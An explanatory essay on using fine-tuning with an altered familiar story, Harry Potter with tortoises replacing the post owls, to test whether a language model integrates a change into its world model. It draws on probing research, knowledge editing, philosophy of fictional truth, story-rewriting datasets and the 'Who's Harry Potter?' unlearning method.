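# Fine-tuning on altered fictional worlds as a test of whether a language model updates its world model

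## What the test asks

Fine-tuning is the further training of a trained language model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Developers use it to correct a model, update it or teach it a new subject. It is hard to tell from the trained sentences alone how fine-tuning affects the rest of what the model has learned about that subject. One test is to take a story the model already reproduces in detail, change something in the story's world, fine-tune the model on the changed version, and then ask it about things the new text left out.

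In the Harry Potter novels, owls carry the post. Suppose someone retells the books with tortoises doing the owls' job and fine-tunes a model on the retelling. The model may then write that a hundred tortoises swooped into the Great Hall at breakfast and dropped letters on the tables, which still describes how birds behave. This indicates a *surface edit*, a change in what the model says in the trained wording or close to it, while what it infers stays the same. Or the model may write that the post takes weeks and urgent news arrives too late to be useful, although the retelling never mentioned speed. This points to *integration*, a change that reaches the consequences of the new fact, leaves unrelated matters alone and holds across tasks.

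The tortoise post illustrates the test but doesn't report an experiment. No published study seems to have run the whole test on a familiar story. Most of the evidence comes from related studies of false facts implanted in a model, invented cities, and novels that researchers try to make a model forget. None of these is quite the same as altering a story the model has already learned.

### Training, fine-tuning and prompting

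A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Kenneth Li's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (The Gradient, 2023) describes training as a game in which the model guesses the next word of a partial sentence. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters based on how the guess turned out. Most of these parameters are *weights*, numbers that set how strongly the nodes of the network connect and that stay the same from one conversation to the next. *Activations* are the numbers the network computes while it reads or writes a particular text, so they differ with every sentence.

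Pre-training, the first and largest round of this training, runs over billions or trillions of examples, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. By the end of it, a large model has already learned about the owls. Fine-tuning on a retold story continues the same prediction task on far less text. If a tortoise brings the letter in the retelling, the model can reduce its error just by raising the probability of "tortoise" where "owl" used to stand. It doesn't have to learn that news now arrives late unless the text includes late news, so a model that integrates the change does more than the training strictly requires.

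Many experimenters fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced as a cheaper method. It leaves the original weights frozen and trains small added matrices beside them. Where a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W₀, LoRA makes the output

h = W₀x + BAx

The matrix A reduces the input to r numbers, and B expands the result to full size again. For the language model GPT-3, whose matrices can measure 12,288 on a side, an r of one or two can be enough. A square matrix of that size has about 151 million entries, while A and B at r = 2 have about 49,000 in total. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins, and subtracting BA afterwards restores it, which makes it easy to compare the model before and after training. Training so few weights does not necessarily make an edit shallow, since a small change early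 in a computation can alter a good deal later on.

A user can also change the output without any training, by writing in the prompt that tortoises carry the post. This use of information in the prompt, with the weights unchanged, is called *in-context learning*, and it often supports better inference than fine-tuning does. Models fine-tuned on a statement of the form "B's mother is A" fail to answer who A's son is, but they answer such questions easily when the statement is in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) studied this gap with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. In one test, the training text gave the names of invented celebrities before their descriptions, and the questions gave a description and asked for the name. The fine-tuned model scored near zero because it always chose names that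 had appeared in the answer position during training. With the whole dataset in the prompt, the score was close to perfect.

The gap varied. When the facts belonged to a larger connected structure, a hierarchy of 110 categories with nonsense names, fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals. It improved much more when the experimenters had a model draw inferences from the training text and added them to it. Both results are mildly encouraging for a retold novel, which is a connected structure and can spell out some of its own consequences. But Lampinen and colleagues built their datasets to avoid anything in pre-training, so the new facts didn't have to displace older ones. A novel retold with tortoises in place of owls does have to displace what the model learned about the owls, although the model has also already learned plenty about how fast a tortoise walks.

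In-context learning also provides a baseline. If a model infers that news arrives late when the prompt contains the change, but not after fine-tuning on the change, then it can make the inference, and fine-tuning failed to store the fact in a form that the inference could use.

### What counts as a world model

The phrase "world model" has no agreed definition, as *Beyond World Models* (2025) acknowledges. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) says the term "often names an ambition more than a well-specified object". Researchers have applied it to simulators, to next-observation predictors and to whatever knowledge a large generative model stores. The paper distinguishes predictors, which specify what is likely to come next; representations, which turn raw observations into usable variables; and causal models, which specify mechanisms and so can be used to answer questions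 about interventions. A model could predict most sentences of the retelling fairly well while still having tortoises swoop, but it would need something closer to a mechanism to work out that news arrives late.

For a story, a workable meaning is internal structure that represents the entities of a domain, their properties and their relations, and that the model uses across many tasks. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give much of this a precise form. Call the world W, and let α be the process that turns it into text. The network computes its activations from the text by a function f₁, and its output from the activations by a function f₂. The activations contain a world model M if there is a simple readout g from the activations to M, and a simple description φ of the world, such that

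φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

In words, describing the world directly gives the same result as writing the world as text, running the text through the network, and reading the description off the activations. For the tortoise post, W is the world of the retelling, and M could be a short list of which animal carries letters, how fast it travels, and whether it goes by air or land.

The readout is often a *linear probe*, a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains to predict a property from the activations. The researcher collects activations for many passages, labels each passage with the property, trains the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method's limitations. A flexible probe may memorise its training labels, which is one reason to prefer linear ones. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information,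 but not that the model uses it.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore add conditions to rule out trivial successes. A world model counts as *learned* only if no equally simple readout recovers it from the input. Otherwise a probe could find the tortoise just because the prompt contains the word. It is *emergent* if no simple readout recovers it from the output either, since a network trained to state delivery times would have to represent them anyway. It is *causal* if the represented state helps to determine the output. For example, changing the speed in the activations from fast to slow should produce a story in which letters arrive late. A world model may also be *local*, holding only for some inputs, and the three speculate that a general-purpose system can achieve no more than this. A local model is desirable for an altered story, because the tortoises belong only in passages about Hogwarts.

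The definition concerns how a system works internally, not how well it performs. A lookup table could predict every tic-tac-toe position from the list of moves, but it would be unhelpful to say the table has a model of the game. The definition also doesn't require the ability to simulate the consequences of actions. The tortoise test requires some of that ability, because the model has to infer a consequence, such as a missed warning, from a state of the world, such as slow post.

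The standard early example comes from networks trained on the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network only on lists of moves, without the board or the rules. Its preferred next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The rate was only 0.02% when the researchers removed a quarter of the tree of possible games from the training data, so memorised games cannot explain the result. Nonlinear probes recovered the state of each square from the network's activations with an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 25% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. When the researchers altered the activations so that a probe reported one disc as flipped, the predicted moves followed the altered board, with an average error of 0.12 squares according to The Gradient.

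Linear probes did badly at first, with error rates above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, got them to work by classifying discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white. A probe for tortoises can likewise miss a representation if the researcher frames the property in the wrong terms. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* later reported that seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral, also learn the board layout.

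All this applies to fiction only by analogy, since a board has an exact state and a novel does not. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg note that even the Othello network relied on brittle heuristics as well as its world model. In September 2025, Quanta Magazine reported that generative models appear to learn "bags of heuristics", or disconnected rules of thumb, instead of world models. A fine-tuned model could well combine a world model with heuristics. For example, it might treat tortoises as slow when answering questions about delivery times but have them swoop in during breakfast scenes.

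### Telling a surface edit from integration

To measure the difference, a researcher needs to ask the model three kinds of questions before and after fine-tuning. Some are close to the trained wording, such as which animal brings Harry's letters. A *consequence question* has an answer that follows from the change but isn't stated in the training text, such as whether a letter that leaves London this morning can reach Hogwarts by dinner. A *control question*, such as which school house Harry belongs to, should get the same answer as before because the change to tortoises doesn't affect it.

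After a surface edit, only the answers close to the trained wording change. If the model has integrated the edit, its answers about consequences also change in the direction the altered world requires, while its answers to control questions stay the same. This pattern should also hold when the task changes from answering questions to continuing a story or finding the mistake in someone else's summary. Results can fall anywhere between these two outcomes. A model can also fail by applying the change too broadly, for example by making everything at Hogwarts slow.

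Research on knowledge editing, which changes particular facts in a model, already scores edits along these lines. Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, introduced the notion of ripple effects, the further updates that an edit implies, and found that prominent editing methods often failed to produce them. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) gives an example from their benchmark, RippleEdits. Suppose an edit gives the musician Prince a different sibling. The profession of Prince's sibling should then become the new person's profession. The sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records should also change, because Prince founded the label, and so should the sibling of "Prince Rogers Nelson", his full name. Prince's mother should stay the same. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood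 Optimization* (2026) still uses this benchmark, with separate measures for the original request, logically implied facts, two-hop reasoning and facts that should not change.

These are facts about real people, and the updates take only one or two steps through a database. Working out that the post is late takes ordinary knowledge of animals and of what people use letters for. A good score on questions about Prince's relatives would be encouraging, but it would not settle whether the model updates its world model.

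A switch in style can also make a change in the model look deeper than it is. *can a language model discover heliocentrism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes fine-tuning a Qwen model on premodern texts that put the Earth at the centre of the universe. Geocentric content in the output rose from 8% to 15%. Nearly all of the rise came from the model writing in a premodern style more often; within that style, it was about as geocentric as before. A model fine-tuned on the retold Harry Potter could likewise mention tortoises when it writes in the retelling's style but still give Hogwarts owls when it writes in its ordinary style.

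### Why use a familiar story

Researchers already often use Harry Potter. A Bloomberg report, which Slashdot reposted in December 2023, attributed this to the books' cultural influence and range of language. For a test of integration, their main advantage is a known baseline. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, found that an unmodified Llama 2 model easily recovers very detailed information from the books, so a researcher can record its answers about owls before changing anything. The lore is also richly connected, so a researcher can look for consequences of a change in many places. And because whoever writes the retelling decides what is true in it, the model can learn that tortoises deliver letters without becoming wrong about the actual world, so long as it keeps the *fictional frame*, its marking that the claim holds in a story. The books' fame is also a drawback,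 because the owls occur so often in pre-training text that one retelling may not easily outweigh them.

Developers face the same question whenever they update a model. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) points out that they routinely fine-tune models on facts that contradict what the models already contain, and that to the model, a true update of this kind looks just like a false fact. If a country gets a new prime minister, an update is of little use if the model gives the new name when asked but still describes the old prime minister as the host of next month's summit. Researchers can use an altered story to look for that failure without any dispute over the facts.

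Khatun and Brown (2024) described this idea early, in *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation*. They eventually wanted to inject fictional facts into a model, or alter real ones, and have it write a story set in the changed world. They first checked whether models had a stable view of the world to alter. They gave nine models 885 statements, ranging from plain facts to conspiracy theories and fiction, and varied the question, asking whether a statement was true, whether it was true in the real world, and whether a user who believed it was right. No model was perfectly consistent, and only zephyr-7b-alpha and GPT-4 Turbo were fairly stable. GPT-3 tended to agree both with a user who believed a statement and with one who believed it was false.

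They then asked four of the models for short stories in which a given statement was true. The stories built on fictional statements all followed the same plot, in which unicorns do not exist until somebody finds one deep in the jungle. None took place in a world where unicorns had always been ordinary animals. This evidence is directly about fiction, but Khatun and Brown did not change any weights, and models from 2023 are a poor guide to those of 2026. The unicorn stories still illustrate failure well. A model that has integrated the tortoise post should be able to write a breakfast at Hogwarts where a tortoise delivers a letter three weeks late and nobody at the table remarks on the tortoise.

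## What should change when a story's creatures change

A researcher has to decide which answers about the tortoise post are right before marking a model's answers. The retelling may not include how long a letter takes to reach Hogwarts by tortoise, and nobody can look it up. But an hour is wrong, several weeks is reasonable, and the tortoise could have any name. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about what separates cases like these. They had human readers in mind, but anyone who writes an answer key for a model faces the same disagreements.

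### What is true in a story

The classic treatment is by the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis (1978), in *Truth in fiction*, treated a sentence like "Holmes lived in Baker Street" as short for "in the Holmes stories, Holmes lived in Baker Street". He explained the longer sentence by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. A storyteller pretends to report facts, so the relevant worlds are those where somebody really does tell the story as known fact. Call this set of worlds T. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) sets out two versions of the account. On Analysis 1, a claim φ is true in the story if and only if

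some world in T where φ holds is closer to our world than every world in T where φ fails.

The Holmes stories never mention Holmes's liver, but it is true in the stories that he has one, because a world where he has one is closer to ours than any world where he doesn't. By the same reasoning, the tortoises that carry the post are slow unless the retelling makes them fast.

Analysis 1 brings in every truth about the actual world that the story leaves alone, including truths that nobody knows. If Napoleon had exactly 100,001 hairs on his head at Austerlitz, he had that many in the Holmes stories too. Unknown truths can also change the plot. In "The Adventure of the Speckled Band", Holmes concludes that a snake reached its victim by a bell-rope. According to a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Truth in Fiction* (2014), the snake is probably a Russell's viper, which could not have climbed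 the rope because it is not a constrictor. On Analysis 1, Holmes seems to have bungled the case. Lewis noted that the story never quite confirms Holmes's conclusion, but most readers would find it strange to decide that he was wrong because of a fact about real snakes.

Analysis 2 therefore measures closeness from the world as the author's community believed it to be. A belief counts if more or less everyone in the community shares it, more or less everyone thinks that the others share it, and so on. Conan Doyle's readers had no such shared belief that vipers can't climb ropes, so Holmes solved the case after all. The drawback is that God exists in a Victorian novel that never mentions religion, because people in Victorian England openly believed in God.

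Kendall Walton's book *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990) contains a similar pair of rules, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. Let p₁, …, pₙ be the claims that are evident in the work itself. Under the *reality principle*, a further claim q is true in the story if and only if

had p₁, …, pₙ been the case, q would have been the case.

The *mutual-belief principle* depends on whether the society that produced the story openly believed that conditional. In Walton's example, a society that believes the Earth is flat produces a story in which a ship sails beyond the horizon. Under the reality principle, the ship sails safely on, but the original audience would have concluded otherwise. Walton considered both principles rules of thumb and doubted that any single rule covers how people read.

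Literary theorists call the same idea the *principle of minimal departure*, Marie-Laure Ryan's term. If a story mentions a winged horse, readers imagine an ordinary horse with wings (Ryan 2012, *Possible Worlds*). A later chapter by Ryan, in *Possible Worlds and Cognition*, sorts inferences into necessary, forbidden and permitted ones. A reader of *Madame Bovary* may not assume that Charles Bovary has one leg, but may imagine Emma with blue or brown eyes. According to the chapter, when a story modifies an earlier one, readers keep its world as close as possible to the original story's world, which they already imagined as close as possible to ours. This rule is the most useful one for a retold novel because it explains why Harry still has a scar in a retelling that never mentions it.

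### Where the accounts disagree about the tortoises

Suppose the answer key includes how long a letter takes to get from London to Hogwarts, which is in Scotland. A tortoise that covers four miles a day would need about four months to carry it 500 miles. Under the reality principle, the true answer is roughly four months, even if no reader ever works it out. Under the mutual-belief principle, it is true only that the post is slow, because people agree that tortoises are slow but share no figure for their speed. The answer "three weeks" is therefore wrong under the reality principle but acceptable under the mutual-belief principle. It seems safer for the key to require only the direction of the change.

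It is harder to say what should happen to the post in winter. Many pet tortoises in Britain hibernate. If the retelling's tortoises are of that sort, then under the reality principle the post stops for several months, including deliveries of Christmas presents. Under the mutual-belief principle, it stops only if nearly everyone in the story's society knows about hibernation. If a language model wrote the retelling, it isn't clear which society that is.

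Ryan's rule for modified stories, minimal departure, gives no way to weigh preserving the original story against keeping the new creature realistic. In the novels, an owl can find a wizard whose address the sender doesn't know. No real owl or tortoise could do this, so a reader who stays close to the original would let the tortoises do it too. The same reader might also let them cross Britain overnight, because letters in the original usually arrive in time for the plot. That preserves more of the story but makes the tortoises much odder. A workable rule is to keep whatever magic explains in the original and drop whatever depended on the owl being a bird. Under this rule, the tortoises can still find the addressee but can't travel as fast as the owls.

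Applied strictly, the reality principle also changes far more than the post. Had wizards depended on tortoises for centuries, they would probably have invented something quicker, and the tortoise post might not exist. *The Real Foundation of Fictional Worlds* (Friend, 2017) makes this kind of objection with *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, where mice designed the Earth as a computer. No one can say what else would be true if they had, yet readers still explain the hero's reactions by ordinary human psychology. Friend's alternative, the *Reality Assumption*, is that whatever is actually true is also true in the story unless the work excludes it, and each exclusion stays local. This suits control questions, since the rest of Hogwarts stays as it was by default. But it doesn't produce the consequences of a change, because Friend presents it as a stock of facts to reason from and not as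 a rule for reasoning.

What is true in a story can also depend on other stories. In Lewis (1983), *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, a dragon called Scrulch breathes fire, although his tale may barely mention it, because the audience has learned about dragons from other tales. A reader who knows the fable of the tortoise and the hare might expect the letters to arrive late but without fail.

The same postscripts also cover inconsistent stories, such as a careless retelling in which tortoises walk in one chapter and fly in the next. Lewis proposed splitting such a story into consistent fragments. The *method of intersection* counts a claim as true in the story only if it is true in every fragment, so there is no truth in the story about how the tortoises travel. The *method of union*, which he came to prefer, counts a claim as true if it is true in at least one fragment. It is then true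 in the story that the tortoises walk and true that they fly, but not that they do both. Either answer from a model trained on that retelling would be defensible, so questions about how the tortoises travel can't test the model until someone makes the text consistent.

### How readers fill in a story

Experiments with human readers concern fiction directly, but they describe people, not models. Readers draw some inferences without trying. In one experiment Friend describes, people read about Tom, who steals from the till of a shop where his friend Joe works and later learns that Joe lost his job over the missing money. They then read a sentence about Tom's guilt faster than the same sentence with pride or shyness in place of guilt.

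Weisberg and Goodstein (2009), in *What Belongs in a Fictional World?*, studied which real-world facts people carry into a story. By Friend's account, participants read three short stories, ranging from wholly realistic to very unrealistic, and judged whether various facts also held in each story's world. The stories didn't mention these facts, and the plots didn't depend on them. Some were mathematical (2 + 2 = 4), some scientific (people have hearts), some social conventions (it is rude to pick one's nose) and some contingent (Washington, D.C., is the capital of the United States).

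In the realistic story, participants accepted about three quarters of the mathematical and scientific facts. In the less realistic stories, they accepted the mathematical facts at the same rate but only about half of the scientific ones. Even in the least realistic story, they accepted over a quarter of the conventions. So readers apply real-world facts to stories selectively, much as minimal departure predicts, but they agree with one another far less than the philosophers' examples suggest. If a quarter of readers' judgments go against arithmetic in a realistic story, researchers need to test a control question about Hogwarts on human readers before they count a model's odd answer as damage from fine-tuning.

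Those facts were all irrelevant to the stories. Readers find it harder to work out what a story's own rules imply. Graesser, Kassler and colleagues (1998), in *Verification of Statements about Story Worlds That Deviate from Normal Conceptions of Time*, gave college students chapters from Alan Lightman's novel *Einstein's Dreams*. Each chapter describes a village with its own rules of time; in one, time flows backward. The students then judged whether statements were true of the village. Some statements repeated the text, and others followed from it. All groups had trouble working out what the rules implied, though those who read more slowly did better. According to Friend, readers with little literary training did about as well as chance on the statements that depended on those rules.

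A tortoise on a long road is much easier to think about than backward time, so people would presumably do better on questions about the tortoise post. Still, a question about consequences is a poor measure of whether a model has integrated anything if most people get it wrong. The researcher should first test the questions on human readers of the retelling.

People don't keep a story's facts completely separate from their other beliefs either. In *The Representation of Fictional Information*, Gerrig and Prentice (1991) used short stories to introduce fictional facts. One experiment showed that these facts influenced readers' judgments about their beliefs. A second showed that readers still kept the information partly separate, and Gerrig and Prentice concluded that readers form hybrid representations. *Memory of fictional information* (2023) argues that keeping track of where one learned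 something cannot by itself explain how people hold fact and fiction apart. For the answer key, every question therefore has to make clear which world it is about. For example, the answer to "Which animals carry letters?" is different in the retelling than in a history of pigeon post.

### Endings that people have rewritten

Researchers can also get an answer key by having people revise the story. In *counterfactual story rewriting*, an editor receives a short story and a new event that contradicts an early one, then changes the ending only as much as the new event requires. *DTO* (Girard and Piccardi, 2026) describes the standard dataset, TimeTravel (Qin et al., 2019), which holds nearly 28,000 human rewrites. In one story, the narrator goes to the park in nice weather, starts sneezing within minutes and has to go home because of allergies. The new event is that it was too rainy for a walk.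 In the human rewrite, the narrator is soaked within minutes and has to go home because of wet clothes. The new event rules out the sneezing but still allows the trip home, for a different reason.

Girard and Piccardi say that early models tended either to copy the old ending or to change too much. These are roughly the two ways of failing the tortoise test. Copying is easy to miss because most of a correct rewrite is identical to the original. Their score subtracts an ending's similarity to the original from its similarity to the human rewrite.

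*Retell, Reward, Repeat* (Liu, Muston and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of a model copying an ending that no longer fits the story. In the original, Kimmy lands in Paris with her classmates, and they happily visit museums and go shopping. In the altered version, the plane crashes over the ocean and everyone on board dies. The human editor kept the museums as something Kimmy had wanted to see and had her parents plan her funeral. A version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human rewrites, repeated the original ending after the crash. In its ending, the classmates could hardly wait to see the museums and Kimmy "was very excited", although they had all died. The AI judge in the study gave this ending the lowest possible mark for logic. When the same base model was trained instead by reinforcement learning with rewards for narrative structure, it wrote that searchers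 found the wreckage at the bottom of the sea.

This is a single example from a small model, which could have copied the original ending from the prompt. The fine-tuning was also meant to teach rewriting in general, not to alter the model's picture of one world. The example is therefore direct evidence about fiction but only indirectly relevant to the tortoise test. The ending does resemble the tortoises that swoop, because the new event is in the text but the sentences after it still belong to the old story.

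Human rewrites are an imperfect answer key. The editors had to change as little as possible, so they may have kept events that the new situation made unlikely. TimeTravel also changes one event in a story of a few sentences, while a new postal animal changes a standing condition of seven novels. People also disagree about what is logical. Liu and colleagues asked three annotators to rate 200 rewritten stories. In one, Evan goes to buy a bicycle, forgets his money and looks around for something else he can afford. Two annotators gave it full marks for logic, one of them assuming that Evan still had some everyday cash. The third gave it the lowest mark because a person without money can afford nothing. Across the 200 stories, the correlation between each annotator's logic ratings and the median of the other two averaged only 0.24, lower than for any other criterion.

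To build an answer key for the tortoise post, a researcher could ask ten people to revise the same owl scenes. A change that all ten make should be required. If only six make it, it is a likely consequence, and a model shouldn't lose marks for leaving it out.

### An answer key for the tortoise post

Some of this disagreement would remain even among perfectly rational readers. Hase and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that the correct revision after a new fact is often underdetermined, because it depends on what else one believes. Their subject is edits to facts about the actual world, but the argument carries over to fiction easily. In probability terms, someone who learns p should move their confidence in q to

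P(q | p) = P(p and q) / P(p)

The quantities on the right come from the person's earlier beliefs. Let p be the claim that tortoises carry the post, and q the claim that a warning sent by post reaches Harry too late. A reader who thinks wizards put spells on everything will give q a lower probability than one who thinks they leave animals alone, and neither is mistaken. The problem is worse when the change is contrary to fact, because it holds in many possible worlds and there is no agreed way to choose among them. For testing, Hase and colleagues built a partly artificial dataset from Wikidata, a public database of facts, so that they could calculate what an ideal Bayesian reasoner should believe after each edit, which nobody can do for Hogwarts.

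Underdetermination affects some questions much more than others, so it doesn't make the whole test arbitrary. For example, an ordinary tortoise can't get from London to Scotland by dinner under any sensible set of background beliefs. The key below therefore has four classes. "Must change" holds under all the accounts above, provided that the retelling doesn't make the tortoises unusually fast or able to fly. "Probably changes" depends on how a reader weighs one departure against another.

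| Class | Question | Answer in the key | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must change | Which animal brings Harry's letters? | A tortoise | The retelling states it |
| Must change | Can a letter leave London this morning and reach Hogwarts by dinner? | No | Tortoises are slow, and everyone knows it |
| Must change | Does the breakfast post come down from above? | No | Tortoises don't fly |
| Probably changes | A friend posts a warning about tomorrow's match. Does it help? | Probably not | It should arrive too late, unless a spell speeds it up |
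| Probably changes | How do wizards send urgent news? | More often by other means, such as through fireplaces | The novels offer faster ways, but the retelling may not show anyone switching to them |
| Must stay | Which exams do fifth-year students sit? | O.W.L.s | The letters stand for Ordinary Wizarding Levels |
| Must stay | Can a wild owl fly? | Yes | The owls lost a job and not their wings |
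| Must stay | Do tortoises deliver letters in actual Britain? | No | The change belongs to the story |
| Undetermined | How many post tortoises does the school keep? | Any plausible number, or "unknown" | Nothing settles it |
| Undetermined | Does the post stop in winter? | Either | It depends on the kind of tortoise and on whose beliefs count |

Theorists disagree about what "undetermined" means. Lubomír Doležel held that a story's gaps are real, so asking how many children Lady Macbeth had is a waste of time. Ryan replies that readers absorbed in the play assume she had a definite number of children, which they don't know. A researcher needn't choose between these views, since neither makes any particular number right. Undetermined questions are still worth asking. If a model's answer is twelve tortoises on Monday and four hundred on Tuesday, it hasn't contradicted the retelling, but it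 probably has no stable picture of the school's tortoises.

The writer of the retelling can also shrink this class beforehand by settling doubtful points in the universe context, a written description of the changed world from which the training documents are generated. For example, it could state that the tortoises don't hibernate. But if the training documents repeat this, the winter question tests recall instead of inference, so the writer has to leave some of the interesting consequences unstated. Control and consequence questions also need separate scores, because in a single total the easy control questions could hide a failure on the consequences.

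### Three ways to change a creature

Replacing the owls with a known animal, as in the tortoise post, gives the most detailed answer key. The model learned a lot about tortoises in pre-training, and the people who check its answers know a lot about them too. The test is whether the model uses that knowledge once fine-tuning has linked tortoises to the post, so the best questions never name the animal. If asked "How long does a tortoise take to bring a letter from London?", even a model that had never seen the retelling would answer that it takes a long time. "How long does a letter take from London?" requires the model to recall that tortoises carry the post.

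The replacement could instead be an invented creature. Suppose the post travels by vennick, a blind burrowing animal that the retelling describes in a few sentences. The model has no stored facts about vennicks, so its inferences have to start from the description. It might work out that letters arrive muddy, or that nobody can send a parcel to a boat. This tests whether the model can add a new entry to its picture of the world, separately from whether it can link the post to an existing one. The answer key is shorter, though, because it can contain only what follows from the few stated traits and from general knowledge of animals. Beverley, Logan and Smith (2025), in *Unreal Patterns*, propose that databases represent fictional things as combinations of actual types, and a model may do something similar. If it treats the vennick as a mole that carries letters, it will get many answers right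 but miss those that depend on how the two animals differ. The test is therefore most informative when the vennick has a trait or two that no mole has.

A researcher can also keep the familiar creature and alter one property. For example, owls might still carry the post but be unable to fly. The model can't succeed by swapping one word for another, because the word "owl" stays, along with everything the model associates with it. Letters should now arrive slowly, and owls should need doors, but they should still hoot and have feathers and large eyes. This change tests precision well because the control questions are so close to it. It is probably the hardest of these changes to train, because what the model learned about owls in pre-training favours the old answer. The answer key also has more doubtful cases, such as what a flightless owl eats and whether anyone still builds an Owlery at the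 top of a tower.

Some consequence questions can be used for all these changes, such as whether a letter from London arrives by dinner, provided that the vennick digs slowly. No published study appears to have compared the changes on one story. A model that answers correctly for tortoises but not for vennicks can draw on old knowledge of an animal but hasn't learned to reason from a newly described one. If it answers correctly for both but has the flightless owls arrive through the window, the likely obstacle is the strength of its existing associations with owls. If it fails on tortoises, the in-context baseline will show whether it can make the inference at all.

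## Rewriting a familiar story by replacing its words

The simplest way to make the tortoise retelling is to replace "owl" with "tortoise" throughout the novels. No published experiment appears to have tested a model fine-tuned on an altered familiar story, so the closest evidence comes from *unlearning*, the removal of chosen knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Wilkens (2026), in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, names *Who's Harry Potter?* as the closest proof of concept for removing literary knowledge. Eldan and Russinovich (2023) replaced about 1,500 of the books' names and expressions with generic ones and used the result to fine-tune a small version of Llama 2. Their results are directly about fiction, but they wanted a model that behaved as if it had never read the books rather than one that had read different books.

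### How the procedure works

Retraining the model without the books was impractical, because pre-training had taken more than 184,000 GPU-hours, while the new procedure took about one. Eldan and Russinovich didn't get good results from training on the books with the goal reversed, which penalizes the model for each correct prediction. This was partly because most words in a novel have little to do with its plot. If a character says "Hello. My name is Harry", reversed training mostly damages what the model has learned about the phrase "my name is". If the text says that Harry's best friends are Ron and Hermione, making "Ron" less likely just makes "Hermione" the top prediction.

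The model therefore needs something else to predict. Eldan and Russinovich used the *generic prediction*, which is what a model that had not been trained on the books would have predicted for each token in them. They estimated it by combining two techniques.

One technique uses a *reinforced model*, a copy that they fine-tuned further on the books and on machine-written discussions and encyclopedia-style entries about them. This copy brings up Harry Potter at the slightest excuse. It completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione even if nothing else in the prompt points to the books. If a token scores higher in the reinforced model than in the original, it probably belongs to the books, so the procedure subtracts the increase:

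v_generic = v_baseline − α · ReLU(v_reinforced − v_baseline)

Each v is a list of *logits*, the raw scores a model gives to the possible next tokens before converting those scores to probabilities. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so only increases affect the result. The number α sets the strength of the subtraction, and Eldan and Russinovich used 5.

The subtraction does little when the original model already gives the books' word a probability close to 1, because the score has hardly any room to rise. It can also make another word from the books more likely. Suppose the original model scores "Ron" slightly above "Hermione" in some scene, and the reinforced model, which has learned the scene better, scores "Hermione" higher. The subtraction then lowers only the score for "Hermione", which makes "Ron" even more likely.

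The other technique uses a dictionary of replacements. GPT-4 read passages from the books, listed expressions peculiar to them and suggested a generic stand-in for each. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball", "house-elves" became "magic servants" and "Harry" became "Jon". Eldan and Russinovich ran the translated text through the original model and used its predictions as training targets for the untranslated text. During the final fine-tuning, the model learns to make the predictions about Harry at Hogwarts that it would have made about Jon at the Mystic Academy.

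Terms that recurred in a passage caused a problem. If the text reads "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'", the target for the last word is "Jon", even though the sentence has already named the speaker as Harry. Training on such targets made the model write inconsistent text. Eldan and Russinovich therefore left every appearance of a term after its first in a passage out of the training loss, and lowered the scores of replacements for terms that had already appeared. The final fine-tuning took only about 150 updates to the weights.

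### One sentence worked through

Suppose a passage contains the sentence "At breakfast, Harry's letter came by owl." The dictionary changes "Harry" to "Jon" but leaves "owl" alone, because it is an ordinary word. The numbers below are invented. The final score is the original model's score minus five times the increase.

| Next word | Original model, reading about Jon | Reinforced model, reading about Harry | Increase (after ReLU) | Final score |
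|---|---|---|---|---|
| owl | 4.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | −5.8 |
| post | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0 | 4.0 |
| courier | 3.1 | 3.3 | 0.2 | 2.1 |

Changing the name isn't enough here. The rest of the passage describes a castle full of wizards, so "owl" is still narrowly the original model's top prediction. After the subtraction, "post" has the highest score and becomes the target. Fine-tuning then trains the model to continue the original words, "At breakfast, Harry's letter came by", with "post". Without ReLU, the subtraction would have raised the score of "post" to 6.5 because its score was lower in the reinforced model than in the original.

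Both techniques mattered. With the subtraction alone, the model still failed basic prompts such as the one about Harry's best friends. Eldan and Russinovich could get the same apparent forgetting with the dictionary alone, but the model did worse on general benchmarks.

### What the model wrote afterwards

To measure forgetting, Eldan and Russinovich had GPT-4 use random passages of the books to write 300 prompts, each inviting a completion that would reveal some familiarity with the books. GPT-4 then graded the completions. A detail unique to the books counted five times as much as a typical fantasy theme that the prompt hadn't hinted at, and apparent lucky guesses counted for nothing. The familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.040 after 20 updates and to 0.007 after 120. A separate measure, the probability of next words that would reveal familiarity in 30 prompts, fell from 0.244 to 0.006.

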